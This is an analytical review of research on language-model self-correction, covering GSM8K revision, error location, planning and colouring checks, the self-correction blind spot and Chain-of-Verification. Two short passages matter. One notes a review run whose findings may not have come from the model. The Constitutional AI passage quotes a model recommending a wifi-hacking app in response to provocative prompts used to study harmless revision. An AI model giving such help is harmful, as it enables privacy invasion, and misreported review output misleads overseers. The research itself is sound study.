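The neutral prompt mainly makes models change fewer answers. With it, GPT-4 Turbo changed 2 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 14 under the old prompt, and corrected 3 wrong answers, compared with 4. This is clearly better than the old prompt, but the net gain over not revising at all is one problem in 200. For ChatGPT on CommonSenseQA, the net gain is one question in 1,221.

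The table also shows why the same r can lower one model's accuracy but not another's. With the "find problems" prompt, Mistral 7B spoiled right answers at about the same rate as GPT-4 Turbo and was far worse at fixing wrong ones. But more than half of Mistral's initial answers were wrong, so it gained slightly while GPT-4 Turbo lost 5 points. If GPT-4 Turbo kept spoiling and fixing answers at the same rates over many rounds, its accuracy by Yang and colleagues' formula would fall to about 83 percent with that prompt and rise to about 96 percent with the neutral one. The 96 percent figure is based on only five changed answers.

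Liu and colleagues found that four models with neutral prompts gained 0.6 to 1.1 points on average across all questions, and they report these gains as statistically significant. ChatGPT had the largest gain, about 38 more right answers out of roughly 3,500. About 27 of these came from HotpotQA and a set of questions about sport, which together make up less than a tenth of the total. A small benefit is plausible, but it varies across question sets.

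Although the two papers have opposite titles, their results for the same model are close. GPT-4 Turbo lost one GSM8K problem in 200 with Huang and colleagues' mildest prompt and gained one with Liu and colleagues' neutral prompt. Both results fit the conclusion that, with a careful prompt, intrinsic self-correction barely helps or harms this model on this task. On other tasks, revision can still do great harm to a newer model. DeepSeek-R1 lost 32.7 points in the Game of 24, which means it changed right answers to wrong ones on at least 32.7% of the puzzles.

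### Temperature

The randomness of a temperature above zero also affects the word that decides whether an answer stands. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would approve its answer with probability q. Liu and colleagues give the probability at another temperature T as:

```
P(approve) = q^(1/T) / ( q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T) )
```

If q is 0.8, the model rejects its answer one time in five at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so about one time in seventeen, and at temperatures close to zero it almost never does. A lower temperature makes the model more likely to keep an answer it leans towards approving, whether the answer is right or wrong, so it should reduce w as well as r.

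On CommonSenseQA, with the neutral prompt and a temperature of zero, ChatGPT changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. At a temperature of 1, it changed 50 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 27, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

GPT-4 Turbo was much less sensitive. Liu and colleagues think this is because it tends to give its reasons before its verdict, so the verdict mostly restates a conclusion it has already reached, whereas ChatGPT tends to give the verdict first. In their best-looking result for GPT-4 Turbo, revision raised accuracy from 81.0 to 84.5 percent on 200 CommonSenseQA questions at a temperature of zero, correcting seven answers and making no right answers wrong. But at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, the model scored between 84.5 and 86.5 percent on the same questions before any revision, so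 revision may only have made up for an unlucky first run. On all 1,221 questions, the net gain was six answers, one fewer than on those 200 alone.

Temperature also can't explain the worst failures. In Kim and colleagues' test, at a temperature of 0, RCI without labels lowered ChatGPT's score on CommonSenseQA by 18.5 points. In Huang and colleagues' test, at a temperature of 1, the score fell by 37.7 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Huang and colleagues' prompt and a newer version of ChatGPT, the score fell by 7.6 points at 0 and 8.8 at 1. The version of the model seems to have mattered more than the temperature.

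### Revising only the doubtful answers

Neutral prompts lower r by making the model change fewer answers, both right and wrong. A more selective method would revise only answers in which the model has low confidence. Students do something similar in exams. Laban and colleagues cite research in which students who changed answers after reflection usually raised their scores, and those students chose which answers to reconsider.

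The break-even condition then applies only to the answers that go through revision. Suppose GPT-4 had marked 20 of its 200 GSM8K answers as doubtful, including six of its nine wrong ones. The other 14 would be right, so w would have to be only 2.3 times r to break even, instead of 21 times. However, the three wrong answers it didn't mark would stay wrong.

Liu and colleagues describe *Confidence Matters* (Li and colleagues, 2024), a study in which a prompt asked models to update their answers according to their confidence, and report that accuracy rose for four models. They also cite research in which models expressed high confidence in wrong answers, which is the method's main weakness. If the answers a model doubted were no more likely to be wrong than the rest, w would still have to be 21 times r, and revision would carry the same risk on fewer questions.

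## Why models miss their own errors

To correct a wrong answer, a model must notice that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. It may instead approve the wrong answer, blame a sound step, or find the faulty step and replace it with another mistake. Noticing errors also requires leaving right answers alone, since a critic that objects to every answer flags all the wrong ones without being able to tell them from the right ones.

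### What went wrong in Self-Refine

In mathematics, self-critique failed mostly because ChatGPT did not detect its errors. Madaan and colleagues report that its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases, although about 25 percent of its initial answers were wrong. Even if the other 6 percent had all concerned wrong answers, ChatGPT would have missed about three quarters of its errors. It rarely began a revision, so the gain of only 0.2 points is unsurprising.

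Madaan and colleagues examined 70 cases from code optimisation and mathematics by hand, half of them successes and half failures. In 33 percent of the failures, the feedback put the error in the wrong place. In 61 percent it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 6 percent the feedback was good but the model applied it badly. They conclude that bad feedback caused far more failures than bad rewriting. But choosing a fix is part of repair, even when it happens in the feedback, so these cases don't show that repair is easy.

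The sample is small, and the percentages fit 33 or 36 failures but not 35. They also add up to 100, which leaves no share for feedback that found nothing wrong, the usual outcome in mathematics. The split therefore seems to cover only failures in which the model reported a problem. In 33 percent of the successes, the model fixed the problem even though the feedback was partly wrong.

### Finding the wrong step

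Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. At least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution to the first four kinds, and they agreed almost perfectly without special expertise. A program marked most of the solutions to the bracket puzzles.

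A solution can contain an error and still end with the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step drops "hypochlorite", but the final answer lists all four words in the right order.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 percent correct when it judged each step separately, but it was checking another model's solutions. Only PaLM 2 was checking its own, and its best score was 24.7 percent.

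The same data also show whether models can simply notice that an answer is wrong. About 85 percent of the answers in the test set were wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would score 78 on the measure Tyen and colleagues used, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4 scored above 78 in 10 of 15 combinations of task and prompt, while PaLM 2 did so in one, by less than a point.

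More thorough checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, its score rose from 65.3 to 90.7 percent on shuffled objects but fell from 67.7 to 10.3 percent on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejects a sound step with probability f, its chance of passing a sound solution with n steps is:

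```
P(pass) = (1 − f)^n
```

With f at 5 percent and 12 steps, about the average for word sorting, the critic would pass only 54 percent of sound solutions.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its errors, the researchers told it which step of its own solution was wrong. The model produced up to eight new versions of that step at a temperature of 1, took one that differed from the original, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen step.

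| Task | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

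Retrying from the true location of an error fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers as retrying from a random location, so locating errors was a bottleneck. More than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every task, so it was not the only bottleneck. PaLM 2 did not need to understand the error or write a diagnosis to make these repairs.

Right answers could still become wrong, because some of them rested on a flawed step that the model then replaced. The researchers calculated that a model with 50 percent initial accuracy on the shuffled objects task would rise to 68.6 percent, while one that started at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent. The losses in the table are based on only 45 right answers per task, or 88 for the brackets task.

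In simulations, gains exceeded losses in most tasks only once about 60 to 70 percent of the error locations were right. The researchers also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate errors in four tasks and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each of the five. It outperformed the large model with its best prompt on three tasks, but never located more than 37.7 percent of the errors.

Newer models do better on the same solutions. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested several reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64 and 92 percent, depending on the task, while GPT-4 scored 17 to 62 percent when a prompt showed it the whole solution at once. With its best prompt for each task, GPT-4 trailed o3 by as little as 1 point, on shuffled objects,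 and as much as 47, on arithmetic.

Not every reasoning model improved on GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 25.0 percent on logical deduction, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt. All these models were reading PaLM 2's solutions rather than their own, so the results show better error-finding in general but not necessarily better self-critique.

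A model that is told its answer is wrong may still fail to diagnose the error. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, their own wrong solutions together with the right answers. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then used it to try the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. If 40 percent of the answers were wrong at the start, that would mean fixing about one in nine of them. Many hints were vague or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Larger models may do better.

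### Checking colourings and plans

Some puzzles are hard to solve but easy for a program to check, which should make them good cases for self-critique. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, used one such puzzle, graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The task is to colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour, and checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. Their 100 graphs had 10 to 17 points and an average of 24 lines.

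In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) ran a similar experiment on 100 Blocksworld problems, in which a plan must turn one arrangement of blocks into another. In both experiments, GPT-4 repeatedly proposed a solution and criticised it, for up to about 15 rounds. The comparison used a sound checker, a program whose verdicts are always correct.

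| Task | GPT-4 alone | With self-critique | With a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 1% | about 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 88% |

In graph colouring, a correct colouring appeared at some point in 40 of the 100 runs, but GPT-4 never recognised one. The four colourings it approved were all wrong. In 39 of the 40 runs, it reported conflicts between points that no line joined, then went on to a wrong colouring. The remaining run ended with a correct colouring only because it ran out of rounds.

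Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 check 500 colourings outside the loop, 118 of which were correct. It approved 30, of which 5 were correct. A random sample of 30 would have included about 7 correct ones.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4's main problem was approving invalid plans. Among the final plans, it approved 54 of the 55 valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41 percent of the plans it approved were invalid.

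The 84 percent false approval rate (38 of 45) applies only to final plans. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so nearly every final plan was one it had approved. In the whole experiment, GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans and rejected about 256. Depending on how many of the rejected plans were invalid, it approved between 13 and 84 percent of all the invalid plans it checked. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that the rise from 40 to 55 percent may come partly from having more attempts.

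The same model rejected nearly every colouring and approved nearly every final plan, so general overconfidence can't explain both results. In both cases, its verdicts reflected a tendency to give one answer more than an ability to tell good solutions from bad.

The checker's verdict mattered more than the detail of its feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems when a sound checker told it only whether its plan was valid. It solved 43 when the checker also named either the first error or all the errors, but that difference could be chance. For colouring, asking GPT-4 to try again worked about as well as giving it a full list of conflicts, and so did having the checker pick any correct answer from 15 separate attempts.

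The number of attempts may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that PaLM 2 did much better when it was told the location of its error. PaLM 2 had one chance to repair each solution, while GPT-4 had up to about 15. With that many attempts and a reliable signal to stop, a model can reach a right answer without identifying what was wrong.

A follow-up from the same group, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), separately tested how well models verify answers, write critiques and use them. Models did poorly at all three on three hard reasoning and planning tasks, and the combined errors often made the self-critique loop worse than a single guess. This is more pessimistic than the result from Tyen and colleagues, whose title suggests that models can correct errors they cannot find. The tasks may explain the difference, since replacing one faulty step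 in a short chain is easier than changing a plan in which every move affects the next.

### The same error in two places

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error either in the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. In the first case the model continues its reply from the error, and in the second it writes a new reply.

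One item asks for 1 + 1. When the model's reply already began with "The answer is 3", the model ended its turn without correcting it. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model corrected it to 2, which shows that it could do the sum.

Tsui tested 14 open models that were not reasoning models, using three sets of items. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into 1,313 solutions to grade-school maths problems. The third has 448 solutions with genuine errors that another language model had made. The measure compares the shares of items on which the model reached the right answer:

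```
blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply / share corrected in user's message)
```

Llama 3.1 8B corrected 1.9 percent of the wrong grade-school solutions when they appeared in its own reply and 65.2 percent when they appeared in the user's message. The blind spot is the relative drop between these two rates, which is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97 percent. It averaged 64.5 percent across the 14 models and three datasets. This average is not the share of errors the models missed, because it leaves out the errors they failed to correct in either place.

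Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. These are the average shares of items corrected:

| Items | Own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Grade-school maths, inserted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Maths solutions, genuine errors | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Adding the word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent, to about 7 percent. The word contains no information about the answer, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections. For these items, the main problem was that the models usually carried on without correcting errors they could correct.

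Two closed models showed the same pattern, with average blind spots of 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui also found the effect outside mathematics. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8 percent on errors taken from two of Tyen and colleagues' tasks, logical deduction and shuffled objects.

The experiment can't show whether "Wait" is safe to use, because every item contains an error. A model that changed its answer whenever the word appeared could score well here and still replace correct answers with wrong ones in ordinary use. Measuring that would require running the same test on correct solutions.

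The two versions differ in where the error appears as well as in who seems to have made it. A model would normally stop after a finished answer in its own reply, but a user's message calls for a response. When the error is in the user's message, the model can therefore reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without noticing the error. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate authorship from position, and limits the claim to "conversational role".

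The blind spot also does not explain why Self-Refine failed in mathematics. Self-Refine uses a new prompt to request criticism, and ChatGPT still approved nearly every solution. The blind spot matters more for whether a model corrects itself unprompted while writing an answer.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

An error that someone inserts into a solution can be easier for a model to correct than one it made itself. A model that can solve the problem will often detect a changed number. Its own error may come from misreading the question or lacking the right method, and the same weakness is still present when it checks its answer.

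Tsui tested this by showing three small models their own natural errors as part of a user's message. The models corrected 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these errors, in sets of 76 to 274. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 9.9 percent of its errors in one collection of maths problems, compared with 65.2 percent of the inserted grade-school errors. Some of that difference comes from harder problems, but the model still corrected only 12.4 percent when the two competition-level sources were excluded.

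Tsui reasonably treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors the models could have caught, since a different prompt might help them catch more. But a few corrections may be lucky second attempts, and about nine in ten natural errors remained uncorrected after the change of speaker. When small models review their own mistakes, lack of knowledge may matter much more than one would infer from the 64.5 percent figure. Tsui also warns against reading that figure as a failure rate in ordinary use.

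### Explanations for the blind spot

Tsui's main explanation is training data. People who write example answers for a model usually write polished ones, without false starts. In five common training sets, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two sets of answers written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 such words.

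To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets. The average blind spot fell by 76 percent. Part of that fall comes from measuring the blind spot as a ratio, because the trained model also corrected fewer errors in the user's message on two of the three item sets. But the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent on grade-school maths and from 13.6 to 61.9 percent on the trivial questions. Over 98 percent of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts.

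In a second experiment, Tsui examined the long lists of numbers that two small models use to represent text internally. Tsui measured how much these numbers differed, on average, when an error was in the model's reply rather than in the user's message. Subtracting that difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own reply raised its correction rate on grade-school maths from 1.9 percent to as much as 31.4 percent. A random change of the same size raised it to 2.8 percent at most.

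This is good evidence that the models' internal record of who is speaking affects whether they correct an error. It can't be the whole explanation, because the change closed only about half the gap. "Wait" also brought a large improvement while hardly moving the numbers in this direction, so it must work mainly through another mechanism.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal numbers and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. A quantity called the spectral radius, ρ, measures this growth. In their theory, the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" has a strength κ between 0 and 1, and it activates correction when:

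```
κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)
```

This condition fails in the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot. If ρ is 1.5, the threshold is −0.2, so any word with a strength above zero would restore correction. If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is a meaningful 0.33, but the theory then predicts no blind spot. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, and the theorem reverses it without a sound reason.

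The theory doesn't match the experiment either. It contrasts errors that a model generates with errors from outside, but in *Self-Correction Bench* the model generated neither, because Tsui inserted the same text in both places. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions came within 3.2 percent of measured blind spots, but that fit can't support a formula that their own derivation contradicts. The training-data explanation has much better support, because the blind spot shrank when Tsui changed the training data.

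### Review in a fresh session

If models overlook errors in their own replies, a simple remedy would be to show them their work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reviewed 30 pieces of its own work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five inserted errors. It reviewed each piece under four conditions, with three runs planned for each.

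The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the reviewer's findings that matched an inserted error) and recall (the share of inserted errors that the reviewer found):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
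| Fresh context, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), though the two reviews also differed in language. It was not clearly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the errors but raised more false alarms. Any finding that didn't match an inserted error counted as a false alarm, even if it identified a genuine flaw in the original work.

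Song first reported that the fresh session had a clear advantage over all three alternatives, then re-examined the records. In one run of the single same-session review, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded the run, unable to confirm that the model had produced these findings. Including it would have made all three advantages statistically significant. The fresh session ranked first in only one of the three runs.

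The fresh session's small, uncertain gain fits the idea that an explicit request to review already overcomes much of the blind spot. A large gain would have suggested that the blind spot carries over to requested reviews. The low recall matters more to anyone who relies on such reviews. Even in the best condition, a 2026 model missed more than 70 percent of the inserted errors.

### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

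In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models answered 500 of the harder grade-school problems in GSM8K, and Li tested each model's self-correction only on the problems it had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected in one revision | Corrected within three rounds |
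|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |

The evidence for the paradox is weak after one revision. The 95 percent confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6 to 35 percent and overlaps the intervals for both weaker models. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The difference after three rounds is much too large to be due to chance. But Li revised only wrong answers, as in the tests with oracle labels, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

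Li's explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors. Misreadings and faulty logic made up 77 percent of DeepSeek's errors, while 62 percent of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that can't identify what went wrong may well mislabel the error. The percentages given for DeepSeek also don't fit a total of 30 errors.

A simpler explanation is that the models were correcting different problems. DeepSeek had already solved most of the easy ones, so its 30 failures were probably harder than the average GPT-3.5 failure. A few may have wrong answers in the key, which no revision could fix. Comparing the models on problems that all three got wrong would show whether the stronger one is worse at correction.

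The recognition rates also lack a control, because Li never asked the models to judge their right answers. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its wrong answers, but a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its wrong answers but corrected 43, so it must have fixed some just by solving the problem again.

Li also had the models locate their own errors and use those locations as hints. With the hints, GPT-3.5's corrections fell from 45 to 26 and Claude's from 43 to 19. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. The two drops are consistent with the benefit that Tyen and colleagues found, because they gave PaLM 2 the true location of each error. A wrong location can direct the model to a correct step and leave the real error in place.

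## Which tasks and outside signals make revision work

Intrinsic self-correction works best on tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. When answers are hard to check, using a search engine or running the model's code can sometimes supply the missing information.

### Answers that are quick to check

A satisfiability problem is a logical formula of the kind that Saunders and colleagues used, in which each variable is true or false and every clause has to hold. In this small one, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

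```
(x1 ∨ ¬x2)  and  (x2 ∨ x3)  and  (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3)
```

Suppose a model proposes that x1 and x3 are true and x2 is false. The first two clauses hold, but the third fails because it needs x1 or x3 to be false. Changing x3 to false repairs the third clause but breaks the second, so x2 has to become true as well. Thirty variables have about a billion possible settings, but checking one still takes only a single pass through the clauses.

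Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on 234 of these satisfiability problems, two collections of questions and three word games, all at a temperature of zero. For satisfiability and the games, the model answered, reread the task and its answer, and gave a final answer. For the questions, it wrote a separate critique before the final answer. The reasoning questions come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has 23 kinds of difficult puzzle, and the expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist academic knowledge. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after revision.

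| Model | Satisfiability | Reasoning, open answer | Reasoning, multiple choice | Expert, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
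| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro in the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because the newer version became unavailable during the study.)

Revision significantly improved every model's scores on satisfiability and on the open reasoning questions. On the two multiple-choice sets, only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved significantly, and two models scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice reasoning set after revision.

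Revision turned at most 2.1 percent of the satisfiability problems from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25 percent of the reasoning and expert questions. These are shares of all items, so they understate the damage where a model had few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 22 of the 200 expert questions correctly. After revision, 17 of those answers were wrong and 22 others were right, which raised its score to 27 but looks more like guessing again than correction. On the satisfiability problems, the same model gained 42 right answers and lost none.

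The satisfiability result is strong evidence that current models can correct their own errors when the check is simple, but the prompts may account for part of the gain. Both prompts told the model to satisfy every clause, so the first prompt included the full requirements, unlike the constrained-generation prompt in Self-Refine. But only the second told the model to check the clauses one by one. If the first prompt had included that instruction, the model might have solved some of the extra problems in a single run.

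The study also has no baseline that uses the same amount of compute. Stav and colleagues did not test how well the model would have done if it had used the second run for a new attempt, and they list voting over several answers among the methods they left out. In practice, someone with a logical formula would check the answer with a program, which needs almost no compute and makes no mistakes.

Revision can fail even when answers are easy to check, because the model still has to do the check correctly. Kamoi and colleagues expected self-correction to work well in the Game of 24, where checking an answer only means seeing whether it comes to 24. When Wan and colleagues later tested this game, revision helped GPT-4o but made DeepSeek-R1's results much worse. The 2023 version of GPT-4 failed at checking graph colourings, which is about as easy as checking clauses. Better models probably explain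 some of the difference, and the instruction to check the clauses one at a time may also explain some of it.

Stav and colleagues also looked for the same pattern within the reasoning questions. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated each of the 23 kinds of puzzle from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain from revision was 0.65, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. Similar ratings of how much reasoning each puzzle needs had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain. Film recommendation was rated among the hardest to verify and as needing the least reasoning, and revision lowered accuracy on it by 4.3 points.

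The correlation has many exceptions. Revision helped most with "zebra puzzles", in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The gain was 16.2 points, although the raters placed these puzzles below the middle for ease of checking. A bracket-matching task was rated easiest to check but gained only 3.1 points. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance with 23 puzzles.

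In the word games, no single move is correct, and the second run works more like a second opinion. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. It gains one point for each target word the partner picks and loses one for each wrong pick. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7 percent of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Such a high rate of change is an unreliable warning sign, although Stav and colleagues suggest treating it as one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed 85 percent of its clues, and its average score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Gemini 3 Pro changed only 38 percent and gained the most.

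Small differences in the games may also be noise. Mistral Large never changed a guess in Wordle, yet it scored 0.018 in the ordinary games and 0.003 in the games with revision.

### Answers that split into separate claims

A model can check a list or a biography one claim at a time, and each check may be much easier than writing the whole answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers those questions, and then writes a final version using the answers.

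"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives an example in which a model is asked to name politicians born in New York. Its draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes and answers a question about each person's birthplace, giving Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two. All of this information came from the model, which evidently already had Clinton's birthplace stored when it put her on the list.

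What the model can see while it answers the questions makes a difference. In the simplest version, the draft is in the same prompt, so the model can repeat its own mistake. In the "factored" version, each question has a separate prompt without the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta:

| Task | Measure | Draft | Checked with the draft in view | Checked without it |
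|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | Names that are right | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Items that are right | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers | F1 | 39% | 46% | 48% |
| Biographies | Facts with support | 55.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft improved the score in every row. An intermediate version, which answered all the questions in one prompt without the draft, scored highest on the first task, at 36 percent. For biographies, an extra step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4 percent.

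Revision can raise the share of right items just by deleting doubtful ones, so the number of right items lost also matters. On the first task, the 36 percent version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38. A user who asked for a list got about one name on average, and nearly two-thirds of the names were still wrong. The biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, but they lost mostly unsupported facts, which fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On the questions with several answers, the model found more of the right answers and made fewer errors.

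The wording of the checking questions also mattered. On the Wikipedia lists, precision was 22 percent with open questions and 19 percent with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed in examples from ChatGPT that the model tends to answer yes to a yes/no question whether or not the claim in it is true. Asking where Bloomberg was born is therefore a better check than asking whether he was born in New York.

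Only about 17 percent of the names in the draft lists were right, while the model answered about 70 percent of the individual questions correctly. This is their best evidence that checking was easier than answering. The percentages measure different tasks, and the method works because of that difference. A question about one person's birthplace has one answer, while the original task requires the model to search its memory for people who fit. Kamoi and colleagues count answers that can be split into parts and checked separately among the few cases in which prompted self-correction succeeds, but they add that many real tasks can't be split this way.

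A model that checks its own answers can correct them only with facts it has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this point to engineering, where facts are specialised and change often, so a model may confirm a wrong answer by relying on the same faulty memory that produced it. In the biography test, Llama 65B with the full method beat PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, on average and on common facts, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

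### Style and safety

Style and safety may be another exception, as Huang and colleagues accept, because a reader can often see from the text alone that a reply is rude or dangerous. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) provided the main example before Self-Refine, in *Constitutional AI*, when they used revision to train a less harmful assistant at the AI company Anthropic.

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify ways in which this reply is harmful, and it answers that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to remove the harmful content, it writes a reply that advises against the idea. They repeated the critique and revision four times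 for each prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random, and then trained a new model on the revised replies.

They scored the replies with a separate model trained on human preferences. Harmlessness rose with each revision and helpfulness fell, which was partly unavoidable because the first reply had helped with the hacking. After reading samples, they judged that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later ones helped less obviously. They also warned that the model's high scores are less reliable.

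The critiques seem to have contributed little. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, even from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a harmless revision, small models did worse, but the difference was barely noticeable for large ones. They kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. The improvement in large models therefore came mostly from the request to remove harmful content.

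That supports an objection from Kamoi and colleagues, who point out that the first prompt never asked for a harmless reply. The objection is right about what the experiment proves, but it matters less for Bai and colleagues' goal. They needed better replies to train on, so that the finished model would behave well without being asked, and a deliberately weak starting point did not stop them from getting them.

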